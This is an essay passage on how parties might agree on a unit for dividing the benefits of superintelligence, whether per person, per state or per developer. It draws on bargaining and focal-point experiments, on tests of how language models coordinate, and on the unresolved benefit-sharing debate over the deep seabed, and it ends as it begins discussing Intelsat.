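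It is still plausible that the distance between the two equal divisions matters, but these experiments did not establish it. If it does matter, superintelligence would be harder to divide, because its equal divisions are much further apart. The $20 player's share falls by a factor of 2.5 if he gives way, while India's would fall by a factor of 34 if it accepted the per-nation rule instead of the per-person rule.

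Tickets also allow compromises that the model leaves out. A pair deciding between 50-50 and 20-80 can choose 35-65, and in Roth and Malouf's experiments the average agreement between fully informed players was roughly halfway between the two equal splits. States could compromise with a compound rule that allocates half of the benefits by population and half equally among states, which would give India about 9.2 per cent. They would still have to agree on the proportions, though half and half is an obvious choice.

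### Experience can choose the equality

Roth and Schoumaker tested whether players' expectations alone could decide the outcome. One player had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize, so equal money again meant 20-80. Each player knew both prizes and played 25 games. In two of the three groups, players unknowingly played the first 15 games against a computer, which was programmed to push one group towards 20-80 and the other towards 50-50. The third group played against people throughout. In the last ten games, everyone played against people from their own group and could see how each opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

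Players with different experience kept getting different results, although the game and the prizes were the same. Someone whose past opponents had always conceded 80 tickets expected the next opponent to do so too, and that opponent could understand why. Either equal split, of tickets or of money, could therefore persist once players expected it. For rival AI projects or governments, an early agreement on something small, such as seats on a safety committee, might lead them to expect the same unit to be used when they later divide something larger.

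### Choosing the fairness that pays

The $20 players who hid their prizes may have known that equal money was a reasonable norm and preferred not to face it. Kagel, Kim and Moser's *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (1996) found similar behaviour in ultimatum games, where one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The players divided 100 chips, worth 30 cents each to one player and 10 cents each to the other. An equal division of chips gave them $15 and $5, while a 25-75 division gave them $7.50 each.

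When only proposers knew that their chips were worth more than the responders' chips, they tended to offer about half the chips. This looked generous to responders, who usually accepted. When both players knew the values, proposers with the more valuable chips still tended to favour equal chips, while responders wanted a split closer to equal money, and rejections were unusually common. Players in an ultimatum game cannot discuss which norm should apply, so the game probably exaggerates how often such a disagreement would prevent a deal.

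People may also sincerely come to believe in whichever rule favours them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had claimed $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had 30 minutes to settle before a judge's decision took effect, and delay cost them both money. Of the 47 pairs who learned their roles before reading the papers, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the 47 pairs who learned their roles afterwards.

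Both groups read identical papers, but the motorcyclists' guesses about the judge's award exceeded the drivers' by about $18,600 on average when players already knew their roles, and by about $6,900 when they did not. The students had a small cash incentive to guess accurately, so the gap was probably not just posturing. In a 1997 follow-up by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, asking players to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the failure rate from 35 per cent to 4 per cent, with about 25 pairs in each group.

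The result strengthens Arbital's argument for agreeing on a method before anyone knows what it will produce. But the parties already know most of what determines which unit of division would favor them. Indian officials know their country has a large population, and AI companies know they are developers. The parties know much less about who will lead the race when it ends, so an early agreement would reduce bias more on whether leaders deserve extra than on whether to count people or states.

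### From two students to rival powers

All these experiments involved two people. Agreement among more parties is likely to be harder, and a failure rate that seems tolerable between two may be too high among six. If a deal among six AI projects required each of the 15 pairs to agree, and each pair failed independently 17 per cent of the time (the rate when both of Roth and Murnighan's players knew both prizes and this was common knowledge), all 15 would agree only about 6 per cent of the time. Real negotiations would not consist of independent pairs, and a majority that had settled on one rule could put pressure on the rest.

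The stakes were also tiny. A player who refused a 50-50 split in the hope of a better one risked losing an expected $2.50 or $10. Governments might be more careful when failure could mean war, or less willing to give way when the prize is permanent. The players could also talk as much as they liked until the deadline, and they knew the experimenters would enforce any agreement. Rival AI projects might not trust one another's messages or have anyone to enforce a deal.

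In a later experiment, *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, tighter deadlines made an equal split less likely and disagreement more common, though they barely changed players' opening proposals or concessions. Disagreement increased more among pairs whose opening proposals were further apart. In a race to superintelligence, governments could also start with far-apart proposals and have little time to negotiate.

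Roth's players also both got nothing if they failed to agree, whatever their prizes. The two students therefore had equal power to refuse, which probably made both equal divisions seem more reasonable to them than they would to a project with a long lead.

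## Matching without talking when several answers stand out

Roth's students could exchange offers until time ran out, but parties who cannot talk get only one attempt to match, and they are unlikely to succeed when several rules are equally prominent. If *n* parties each pick at random among *k* rules, each party after the first has a 1 in *k* chance of picking the same rule as the first, so all of them match with probability (1/*k*)ⁿ⁻¹. With three rules, that is 1/3 for two parties and 1/243 for six.

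One rule will probably be more prominent than the others, which makes a match much more likely, but a rule prominent enough for two superpowers may not be prominent enough for six laboratories. If each party independently picks the leading rule with probability 0.9, two parties both choose it 81 per cent of the time, and six all choose it 53 per cent of the time. At 0.8, the figures are 64 and 26 per cent. Each of six parties would have to pick it with probability 0.965 to do as well as two parties do at 0.9. Even at 0.99, all 193 states would choose it only 14 per cent of the time. If six strangers chose heads as often as Schelling's respondents did, all six would choose it only about 40 per cent of the time.

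These figures hold only if the parties choose independently. Officials who went to the same universities and read the same newspapers would tend to make the same choice, so unanimity would be more likely among them.

### Picking and matching

An option can stand out for three reasons. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied them in *The Nature of Salience*, using games where players only had to give the same answer, and Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. In primary salience, people may give the same answer even when nobody rewards them for it. In secondary salience, they choose what they expect others to pick. In Schelling salience, they look for an answer that is unique in some way, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. People who are trying to match rely on all three. An official might personally favour the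 per-person rule but write down the per-nation rule because she expects other diplomats to think of it.

Matching is still far from certain. In Ballestero and colleagues' version of the experiment, people had to name an item from a broad category, such as cities or letters of the alphabet. Two people who were paid for matching gave the same answer 31 per cent of the time on average. That is much better than chance when there are hundreds of cities to choose from, but it is too low to rely on for a settlement.

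### One share per player or one per ace

In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested what happens when there are two ways to divide money equally and the players can't talk. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) describe the design in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. Two players each received four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos, and the four aces together were worth £10. Each player demanded a sum, and they had an agreement if the demands totalled £10 or less. Dividing the money equally per player gave each £5, while dividing it equally per ace gave each player £2.50 for every ace they contributed.

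When both players had two aces, the two rules gave the same answer, and 95 per cent of players demanded £5. The rules differed when one player had three aces and the other had one. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent demanded £5 and 33 per cent demanded £2.50. Of those with three aces, 52 per cent demanded £5 and only 12 per cent demanded £7.50, while 24 per cent demanded £6, a round number in between.

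These percentages imply that a random pair with unequal aces would agree between 54 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on what the remaining players demanded. With two aces each, the figure is at least 90 per cent, so a second equal division made agreement less likely. Pairs with unequal aces can agree this often partly because players are paid even when their demands total less than the sum available. If the player with one ace asks for £2.50 and the other asks for £5, both get paid and £2.50 goes unclaimed. If both players had needed to name the same rule, only about 29 per cent of pairs would have matched.

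The equal share per player was the stronger focal point, even among players who would have gained from counting aces. Like Roth's equal tickets, this result favours equal shares for whichever parties are negotiating. Population and computing power are more like the aces. But the players got their aces by luck, and a government may insist on counting its population, or a company its data centres, more stubbornly than a student would insist on counting aces.

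### Naming a split or claiming a share

Two other experiments seem to disagree about how well focal points work when players' interests conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), asked pairs of players to choose X or Y and paid them only if they chose the same one. When either option paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives a random pair a 64 per cent chance of matching. When X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y did the reverse, the chance of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent they would get by tossing coins. It was 46 per cent with payoffs of $6 and $5, and 47 per cent with $10 and $5.

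When the gap was 10 cents, players failed to match because both sides tended to give way. Those who would gain from X chose it less often than those who would lose. When the gap was larger, they failed because most players on both sides held out for the option that paid them more. Crawford and colleagues suggest that players use "level-*k*" reasoning, in which each expects the other to think one step less than he does. A player who expects a selfish partner gives way, and if his partner reasons the same way, they fail to match.

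Higher stakes may not help when players' interests conflict. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tripled the payoffs in similar games, and players made more use of the prominent label only when their interests coincided. Groups, which make many decisions in governments and companies, may do somewhat better than individuals. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that pairs of people deciding together chose the focal option more often than single players did, especially when payoff differences were small.

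Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, got better results by letting players claim objects. Each player had a base on a 9-by-9 board that also held discs worth money. The players separately marked the discs they wanted. If they marked different discs, each kept the ones they had marked, but if both marked the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each base had one disc near it, while in others the positions gave no obvious hint about who should take which disc. The table shows the games with two discs, as reported by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng. The last two columns give the average share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

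| Values of the two discs | Left and right players who claimed the near disc | Money earned, one disc near each base | Money earned, no obvious hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 76% and 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 66% and 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 66% and 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness helped significantly when the discs were worth 6 and 5 or 8 and 3, but not when they were worth 10 and 1. The results of the two experiments probably differ because the players were choosing between different kinds of things. In the first, each option was a pair of payoffs, so players had to think about who would get more, and the letter X had no connection to either player. In the second, a disc beside a player's base seems to belong to that player, much as it would outside the laboratory, so its position directly suggests who should take it.

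In AI, possession is the closest equivalent to a disc lying beside a base. A data centre in China seems to belong to China, and a model on Google's computers seems to belong to Google. This cue supports the existing distribution rather than any of the equal rules. It might also be too weak, because closeness stopped helping once one disc was worth ten times the other, and the equal rules give a country like India shares that differ by more than that.

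Unequal payoffs hinder matching less than disagreement about who should get the larger one. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng tested this with the pizza night game, in which a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants and she will enjoy the evening more than he will at either. Players matched more often in this game, even with payoffs of 17 and 4, than when each preferred a different option. Choosing whether to give equal shares to people, nations or developers is the harder kind of matching problem, because each rule favors different parties.

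*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) gives no reason to think that parties who cannot talk would coordinate better merely because they did not yet know which rule would favour them. Players who knew only their own payoffs could not ignore them, and the closeness of a disc then had little effect on their choices. Even players who did not know which disc was worth more to either of them claimed the near one less often than in a game with equal discs. Agreeing early, as Arbital recommends, may still reduce bias in open talks.

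A little communication can make a large difference. In a game used by Cooper and colleagues (1993), two players could match in two ways. One paid 600 points to a player called Row and 200 to the other, and the second reversed the payoffs. The pair reached Row's preferred result 19 per cent of the time without communication and 96 per cent of the time when Row could send one non-binding message. They also reached it 63 per cent of the time when Row instead had the option of leaving the game for 100 points each, which no sensible Row would take. That option probably worked by drawing attention to Row. An announcement might settle a dispute between rival equal-share rules if everybody knew which party would speak first, but the parties would still have to agree on who that was.

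When players could talk for longer, closeness became less important. In a 2014 experiment, Isoni and others gave pairs 90 seconds to see each other's claims and change their own. The players rarely left money unclaimed, and after that they made the division as equal as they could. They used closeness mainly to decide who got the larger share when several divisions were equally good on both counts.

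### An option with no close rivals

Parties faced with several similar rules might also choose something quite different. Bacharach's variable frame theory explains how this could happen, and Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) tested it in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*. The theory assumes that people choose rationally among the options as they see them. How they see the options depends on their frame, the set of attributes they happen to notice, which comes from perception rather than reasoning. Suppose one of four wooden blocks has a slightly different grain. Players can choose "the odd block" if they notice the difference, but otherwise they can only pick a block at random.

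The player who notices the grain must also consider whether his partner has noticed it. If a class contains *m* options, and the partner notices the class with probability *v* and picks from it whenever he does, a player who picks from it has a *v*/*m* chance of matching. A pair of blocks that only half of people would notice gives a 25 per cent chance, which is worse than the 33 per cent chance from three blocks that everybody notices. In Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment, players did weigh a class's smallness against the chance that the partner had noticed it.

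The three equal rules are like a class of three that everybody notices, and the existing distribution might be a class of one. Aiming for the existing distribution beats choosing randomly among the equal rules if *v*, the chance that each other party notices it and makes the same choice, is more than one in three. This threshold is the same for two parties and for six, because *v*⁵ exceeds (1/3)⁵ whenever *v* exceeds 1/3. But beating a random choice doesn't make a match among all six likely. A party that aims for the existing distribution has only a 3 per cent chance of being joined by all five others if *v* is 0.5, and a 59 per cent chance if *v* is 0.9.

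A 50–50 split between the United States and China could also stand out, because it is the only option with just two shares. For those two governments, it would also be the equal share per player that most people preferred in the card game with aces. The existing distribution could mean shares of wealth, computing power or military strength, so the parties would have to think of the same one.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes when a unique option can let players match even if they find different things prominent. The options are sorted into groups whose members are equally prominent to each player. If exactly one group has a single member, both players can choose it, whatever they think of the rest. The existing distribution would meet this condition only if both parties saw the three equal-share rules as interchangeable.

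Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that people often ignore the option that differs from the others when those others are famous. Students in San Diego could win $5 by choosing the same item as a partner from a set of three. When the set was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, and a random pair had about a 47 per cent chance of matching. When it was Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 per cent chose Shanghai, and the choices were spread so evenly that the students did no better than chance. When Tianjin was paired with Lincoln and Washington, 22 per cent chose it. Yet 92 per cent of another group picked Shanghai when asked to find the item that differed from the others, so the students could see that it was different but did not use this to coordinate.

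"One person, one vote" and the equality of states are both famous rules, more like Lincoln and Washington than like Buchanan and Pierce. Some parties may therefore name one rule and some the other, rather than generally moving to the existing distribution. The per-developer rule has no comparable history and stands out less, like Tianjin among Chinese cities.

Groups also differ in how they use an odd option. Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss an earlier experiment in which Bardsley and others gave Dutch players a list of four capitals and Mannheim. When guessing what somebody else would pick, 17 per cent chose Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when they were trying to match. English players had a similar list with Calais as the odd town, and 61 per cent chose Paris. Players within each group coordinated fairly well, but a player who looks for the odd town will often fail to match one who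 looks for the most famous city. The same could happen between diplomats and engineers who approach the division of superintelligence differently.

People are more likely to match on the option that differs from the rest if it also pays fairly. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three ways to match, two of which were mirror images. Players were more likely to choose the third when its payoffs were more equal than the others, and less likely when another option would have paid everyone more. Jackson and Xing (2014) found something similar with three colours. Purple favoured one player and Orange the other, while Green gave both the same middling amount. Green was the most common choice when the experimenters emphasised no colour. A compound rule that gives every party a middling share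 resembles Green, whereas the existing distribution leaves most people with very little.

### The groups on the page

Which rule stands out may depend on how the possible recipients are listed. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people tend to spread an allocation evenly over whatever groups they see. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because grouping the same options differently changes the result. It appeared when people gave money to beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over future periods and chose items to consume from a menu. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe the same tendency when people divide scarce resources or assign probabilities.

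Suppose a questionnaire asks who should receive the benefits of superintelligence and lists six AI companies and "the public". Someone who spreads the benefits evenly gives the public a seventh, or about 14 per cent. If the questionnaire lists 193 states and "the AI industry" instead, an even spread gives the industry about 0.5 per cent. Neither version includes an instruction to divide equally. If all the parties saw the same list, they might easily give matching answers, but the person who wrote the list would have chosen which units get equal shares.

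Experienced negotiators would probably be harder to influence. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with stronger preferences or more experience of telling the options apart. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) does not dispute that partition dependence exists, but it reports three experiments that could not reliably reproduce the effect. They were based on one of the original studies, which had grouped consumer goods visually. A list is thus more likely to influence a public consultation than the final stage of treaty negotiations. Even so, a diplomat who is not swayed by a list may follow it because she expects the other delegates to.

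### Language models as negotiators

Governments or companies might use language models as advisers or negotiators, and copies of the same model match very well. Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and a group of people the same open-ended questions. When trying to match, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for people. Different models matched each other less often than copies did, but more often than people did.

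Much of this success comes from the similarity between copies. When the aim was to give different answers, copies still gave the same one 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people. Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself, or a person, changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on its success. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in matching pennies, a game in which players want to be unpredictable. When models reasoned without a source of random numbers, two copies in one of the roles took the same action at least 83 per cent of the time in nearly every game.

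If six projects all asked the same model which rule to propose, they would probably get the same answer. That would solve the matching problem but give the company that trained the model a great deal of influence over the unit of division. Projects that each used their own model would have more trouble matching. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test on a web forum, asked five models from different companies to match each other on 75 prompts. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible four. The models did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe", where the answer was Paris, and worse on open-ended ones.

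Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with the people in Bardsley's Dutch and English experiments. They scored each group by how often its members matched relative to chance, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Llama models 2.24 and Qwen models 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, Llama models 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14. A mixed set of models did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions, because different model families often chose different answers. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then often chose the first option on a list that the experimenters had put in random order.

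A model and a person can each coordinate well with their own kind and still fail to match each other. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people trying to match chose Florida, for a score of 2.88. Models given a hint to look for the odd one out scored 2.86, but they mostly chose Ontario, the only Canadian option. Telling models that they and their partner came from Nottingham raised their overall scores on the Nottingham questions, to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen, but did not help with this question.

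People may also behave differently when they face a model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had people play a number-guessing game for money against other people and against language models. They chose lower numbers against models, and more of them chose zero, the game-theoretic solution. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. A negotiator with similar expectations might give up a familiar rule because he thinks the model will choose a more logical one.

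Conflicts of interest are difficult for copies because they tend to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. In one game, like the one with X and Y, both players want to match but prefer different options. If each copy holds out for the option it prefers, they choose different options and get nothing. Several small models did much worse in this game than the poorest equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The two strongest models in the test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did better than that equilibrium.

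The researchers also tested groups of four to six agents, but only with small models because running the two strongest would have cost too much. On their scale, 0 was the poorest equilibrium and 1 was the best possible result. In a game that rewarded two teams for making similar choices, the two best of these small models scored 0.13 when each agent had two options. With three options, one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12. Six parties choosing among three rules would face a harder task, because they would all have to make the same choice, which the test did not require.

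Aharon and colleagues also had models play a version of the disc game against recorded choices by students. Each side assigned every disc to one of the two players, and both players lost a fifth of the value of any disc on which they disagreed. With no special instructions, the larger of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-120B, averaged 28.5 points, and the students averaged 32.0. The smaller model scored about the same as the larger one, but the students paired with it averaged only 18.8. The larger model played much like a simple strategy that gives every disc to the nearest player.

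## The deep seabed: states or people

Governments can agree that something belongs to everyone without settling whether to divide it by state or by person, as they did with the minerals of the deep seabed. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. By 1971 a UN committee had received a paper on possible ways to share the proceeds, but governments have still not chosen one.

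### One owner, several beneficiaries

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the declaration into treaty law. Its mining rules cover "the Area", the seabed outside any country's jurisdiction, where nodules contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Article 137 gives all rights in these minerals to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of member states, manages the minerals on mankind's behalf and would collect royalties from companies that mine there.

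Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, wherever states are located and whether they are coastal or landlocked. It also requires particular attention to developing states and to peoples who have not gained full independence, and it obliges the International Seabed Authority to share the financial benefits equitably. The article mentions mankind, states and peoples but fixes no share for any of them. The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) finds two aims in this wording, since shared ownership gives every owner a claim and the attention to developing states implies moving money from rich countries to poor ones.

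The Authority did decide that its member states are the beneficiaries, because together they represent humanity. A country's population may therefore affect the size of its share, but its government receives the money, and people in non-member states such as the United States are not counted. Leaving them out raises India's share of the relevant population from 17.8 to 20.5 per cent.

The United States and several other rich countries rejected the convention's original mining rules, so governments rewrote them in a 1994 agreement. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, but kept the common heritage principle and the duty to share. They also created a 15-member Finance Committee to recommend how to share the money. The committee must reach consensus on questions of substance, and for now its members must include nominees of the five largest contributors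 to the Authority's budget. Each member state has one vote in the Assembly, which makes the final decision. One committee member could therefore block a formula that most states supported.

Before any revenue is shared, it must also cover the Authority's running costs, and some must then go to a fund for developing countries whose mineral exports suffer from seabed mining. Covering the running costs mostly helps rich states, because member states now pay them on a scale that follows the UN's. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), no member should pay more than 22 per cent or less than 0.01 per cent. The committee recommended a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 combined. At that level, the first $15 million or so of annual revenue would save the largest contributor up to $3.4 million a year and the smallest about $1,500.

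### Population, income and a square root

Since 2018, the Finance Committee has supervised work on formulas for the rest of the money. It tested three. All of them borrow from the method for setting UN contributions, on the reasoning that governments have already accepted it. The first, which the Authority calls the original formula, has three steps.

1. Take each state's share of the population of all member states. India has 20.51 per cent and China 21.23 per cent.
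2. Divide the average income per head across member states by the state's own income per head. India's income was $1,916 and China's $9,320, so India's weight is about 4.9 times China's.
3. Multiply the population share by the weight, then scale the results so that all the shares add up to 100 per cent. India gets 27.72 per cent and China 5.90 per cent.

The second formula, the geometric mean, takes the square root of the product in step 3 before scaling. This shrinks the differences between states, giving India 7.23 per cent and China 3.34 per cent. The third keeps the original formula but adds a floor and a ceiling to each state's share. The floor is the only part of the three formulas that gives states something simply for being states.

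The table compares the first two formulas with an equal division among the 167 states that were members in 2022 and with a division by population alone. The Authority's summary lists no large rich state, so the third row scales India's figures to a state with a tenth of India's population and twenty times its income per head, roughly like Japan.

| State | Equal per state | Per person | Original formula | Geometric mean |
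|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.60% | 20.51% | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 0.60% | 21.23% | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| A state like Japan | 0.60% | 2.05% | 0.14% | 0.51% |
| Somalia | 0.60% | 0.22% | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | 0.60% | about 0.0002% | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

The Authority prefers the geometric mean and presents it as a balance between population and income, but it is also a compromise between people and states. Suppose two states have the same income per head and one has 100 times as many people. The larger state would get 100 times as much as the smaller under the original formula, the same amount if the money were divided equally among states, and 10 times as much under the geometric mean. Somalia, with about a hundredth of China's population and very low incomes, would receive nearly as much as China. If governments passed the money on equally, a Tuvaluan would get at least 200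 times as much as an Indian, even though the average income in Tuvalu was nearly three times India's.

Using the square root also rewards splitting, as equal shares per developer do. If India became 28 states of equal size and income, their combined share would rise from 7.2 to about 29 per cent, whereas under the original formula it would not change.

The Authority chose the geometric mean partly because it produced the lowest inequality of the three. But its main chart measures inequality against a line of perfect equality among member states, so an equal payment to each state would score perfectly. The chart therefore favours formulas that move towards equal payments per state, whatever the states' populations. The longer study behind the summary, the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2021), also includes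 per-capita measures.

The strength of the income adjustment is another technical-looking choice that affects how much each state receives. The formulas raise the weight in step 2 to a power, η, which is 1 in the table. With η at 2, the original formula would give Somalia more than three times as much as India. The International Seabed Authority found that raising η from 1 to 2 left more states worse off than better off.

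In the table, India and Somalia would do best under the original formula, China and the state like Japan under a plain division by population, and Tuvalu under equal shares per state. Well over a hundred members have fewer people than the average member, so most states would gain if the Authority replaced a division by population with equal payments to each state. All three formulas that the committee tested start from population, though one might expect somebody to have pushed hard for equal payments in an assembly where each state has one vote.

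This is modest evidence that people think of population more readily than statehood when dividing money, even if they are diplomats whose votes are equal. The evidence is only modest because the treaty's concern for poor countries already requires considering need, and because the analysts who wrote the formulas didn't have to get 167 governments to sign one. The Authority also published an online calculator that shows what any member would receive under each formula, so every government can look up its share before taking a position. This goes against Arbital's advice to agree on a method before anyone can see its results.

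### A fund that postpones the division

The sums may be too small to be worth dividing. If the Authority had $100 million to distribute in a year, the geometric mean would give India $7.2 million, or about half a cent per person, and Tuvalu $12,500. The Authority expects the returns to many countries to be very small at first. Greenpeace, which opposes deep-sea mining, published an analysis by the lawyer Harvey Mpoto Bombaka and the economist Ben Tippet that called the likely payments to developing countries token.

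The main alternative is to keep the money in a common fund and spend it on things that benefit everyone, such as deep-sea research. $100 million a year would pay for a good deal of marine science, while an Indian could buy nothing with a share of half a cent. A fund could also save some of the revenue for later generations, who are part of mankind too but have no government at the talks.

When the Council, the Authority's executive body, discussed the idea in December 2021, most of the delegations that spoke supported a fund for marine research. Some wanted it to pay for wider public goods, including work on climate change and infectious diseases. Others gave priority to marine biodiversity, asked for regional science centres, or stressed the needs of the poorest, landlocked and small island states. The governments had avoided a dispute over shares but now disagreed about how to spend the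 money, and some uses favour particular countries, as a science centre favours the region where it is built.

The fund now has a new name, the Common Heritage Fund, and draft financial rules, but its role in the regime is still unsettled. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2025), the committee discussed it in 2023 and 2024 as either an alternative or an addition to direct payments. In June 2025, the economist Dale Squires presented a report on sharing royalties at an online seminar for the committee, which referred to a UN index of countries' vulnerability. At the committee's July meeting, an unnamed member submitted another formula for direct payments. The committee then asked for a full plan for the fund.

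A consultant delivered that plan in 2026. According to the International Seabed Authority, the committee considered it in July and discussed whether the fund should distribute benefits directly or indirectly, and what conditions to set for recipient states. These discussions reopened the question of who gets how much, which the institution was supposed to avoid.

Two weeks later, Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil, Argentina and others told the Council that work on the fund should not rule out other ways of sharing the proceeds, and proposed a separate agenda item on alternatives, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2026* (2026). Mexico and Chile joined Brazil, Costa Rica and Argentina in asking for work on those alternatives. These requests do not amount to support for a particular unit, and the governments may simply have wanted to keep the option of direct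 payments until they knew what the fund would offer them.

### Decades without a formula

Governments can agree on a common owner and still leave the unit of division open for decades. They have held to the common heritage principle for 56 years and to the duty of equitable sharing for 44, yet no single formula has become obvious to them. Habryka's hope that people would agree on equal weight to avoid a fight assumes that they would find it easy to choose the unit once they accepted the aim. The seabed negotiators accepted a similar aim but produced three formulas, a fourth from one member, and a fund.

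But the delay is poor evidence that rival units make agreement impossible. No company has begun commercial mining in the Area, so there is no revenue to share and a government loses nothing by waiting. More than 45 states want a moratorium on mining and have even less reason to hurry. The talks were also open and had no deadline, so they are weak evidence of whether governments would choose the same rule if each had one chance to name it without communicating. A superintelligence might create its wealth within a few years, which could force the parties to agree or could let whoever held the wealth keep it while they argued.

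The law of outer space is vaguer still. Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, notes that a Soviet draft of 1963 had named "the whole of mankind" as the beneficiary. The negotiators changed this to countries, though the final article also calls space "the province of all mankind". The treaty has no formula for sharing the benefits and no body to apply one. Scholars disagree about whether a state must merely avoid harming others, do things that benefit all countries to some degree, or make sure that poorer countries can really use the benefits. The treaty also does not make space common property, so on Deplano's reading a state that uses it owes the others no compensation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 did declare the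 Moon's resources a common heritage. It called for equitable sharing, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploration, but only 17 states had ratified it when Deplano wrote, none of them a major space power. Plans to divide the galaxies after superintelligence would therefore have to choose their own unit of division, because existing space law does not provide one.

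### Mining without the Authority

The Authority may not control the revenue by the time its members agree how to share it. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists benefit-sharing among the unresolved parts of the mining code after the Council's March meeting. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reports that the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wanted to finish the code by the end of the year, partly in response to American plans. The annual session closed at the end of July without an agreement, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

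The United States never joined the convention and claims the power to license its own companies under a 1980 law. President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing in April 2025. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026, NOAA, the American ocean agency, began allowing companies to apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time. The next day, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary for rights to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. NOAA found in May that the application met the law's requirements, and the company expects the permit process to end by early 2027. Critics argue that such mining would violate international law, and other countries' courts may act against the companies involved.

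The American position makes sense as bargaining. If the United States joined, and its income per head were about thirty times India's, the geometric mean would give it roughly 0.6 per cent of whatever the Authority distributed, about the same as an equal share per state. A division by population would give it nearly 5 per cent. Under either formula, it would gain more from mining by its own companies, if it could get away with it, than from a share of a common pool, so a better formula would probably not change its position.

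Some small members face a similar temptation. The area in the American application partly overlaps areas that The Metals Company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga may explore under contracts with the Authority. The geometric mean would give Nauru $4,200 of every $100 million shared, so its government has far more reason to care about a mining company's sponsorship payments than about which formula the Finance Committee recommends.

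## Intelsat: votes per nation and votes per investment

Governments could postpone a formula for the seabed because nobody was mining it. The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, had less time in 1964 because an American company had already ordered the first satellite. They had to decide how many votes to give the United States, which had the technology and would pay for most of the system. At first they allocated votes based on investment. When they renegotiated, they adopted a rule that counted both states and investment.

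### An American majority

President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in 1961, in the same speech in which he proposed the moon landing. Congress passed a law on the system the following year. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a privately owned company, was formed on 1 February 1963 (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers were to hold half of its shares and the public the other half.

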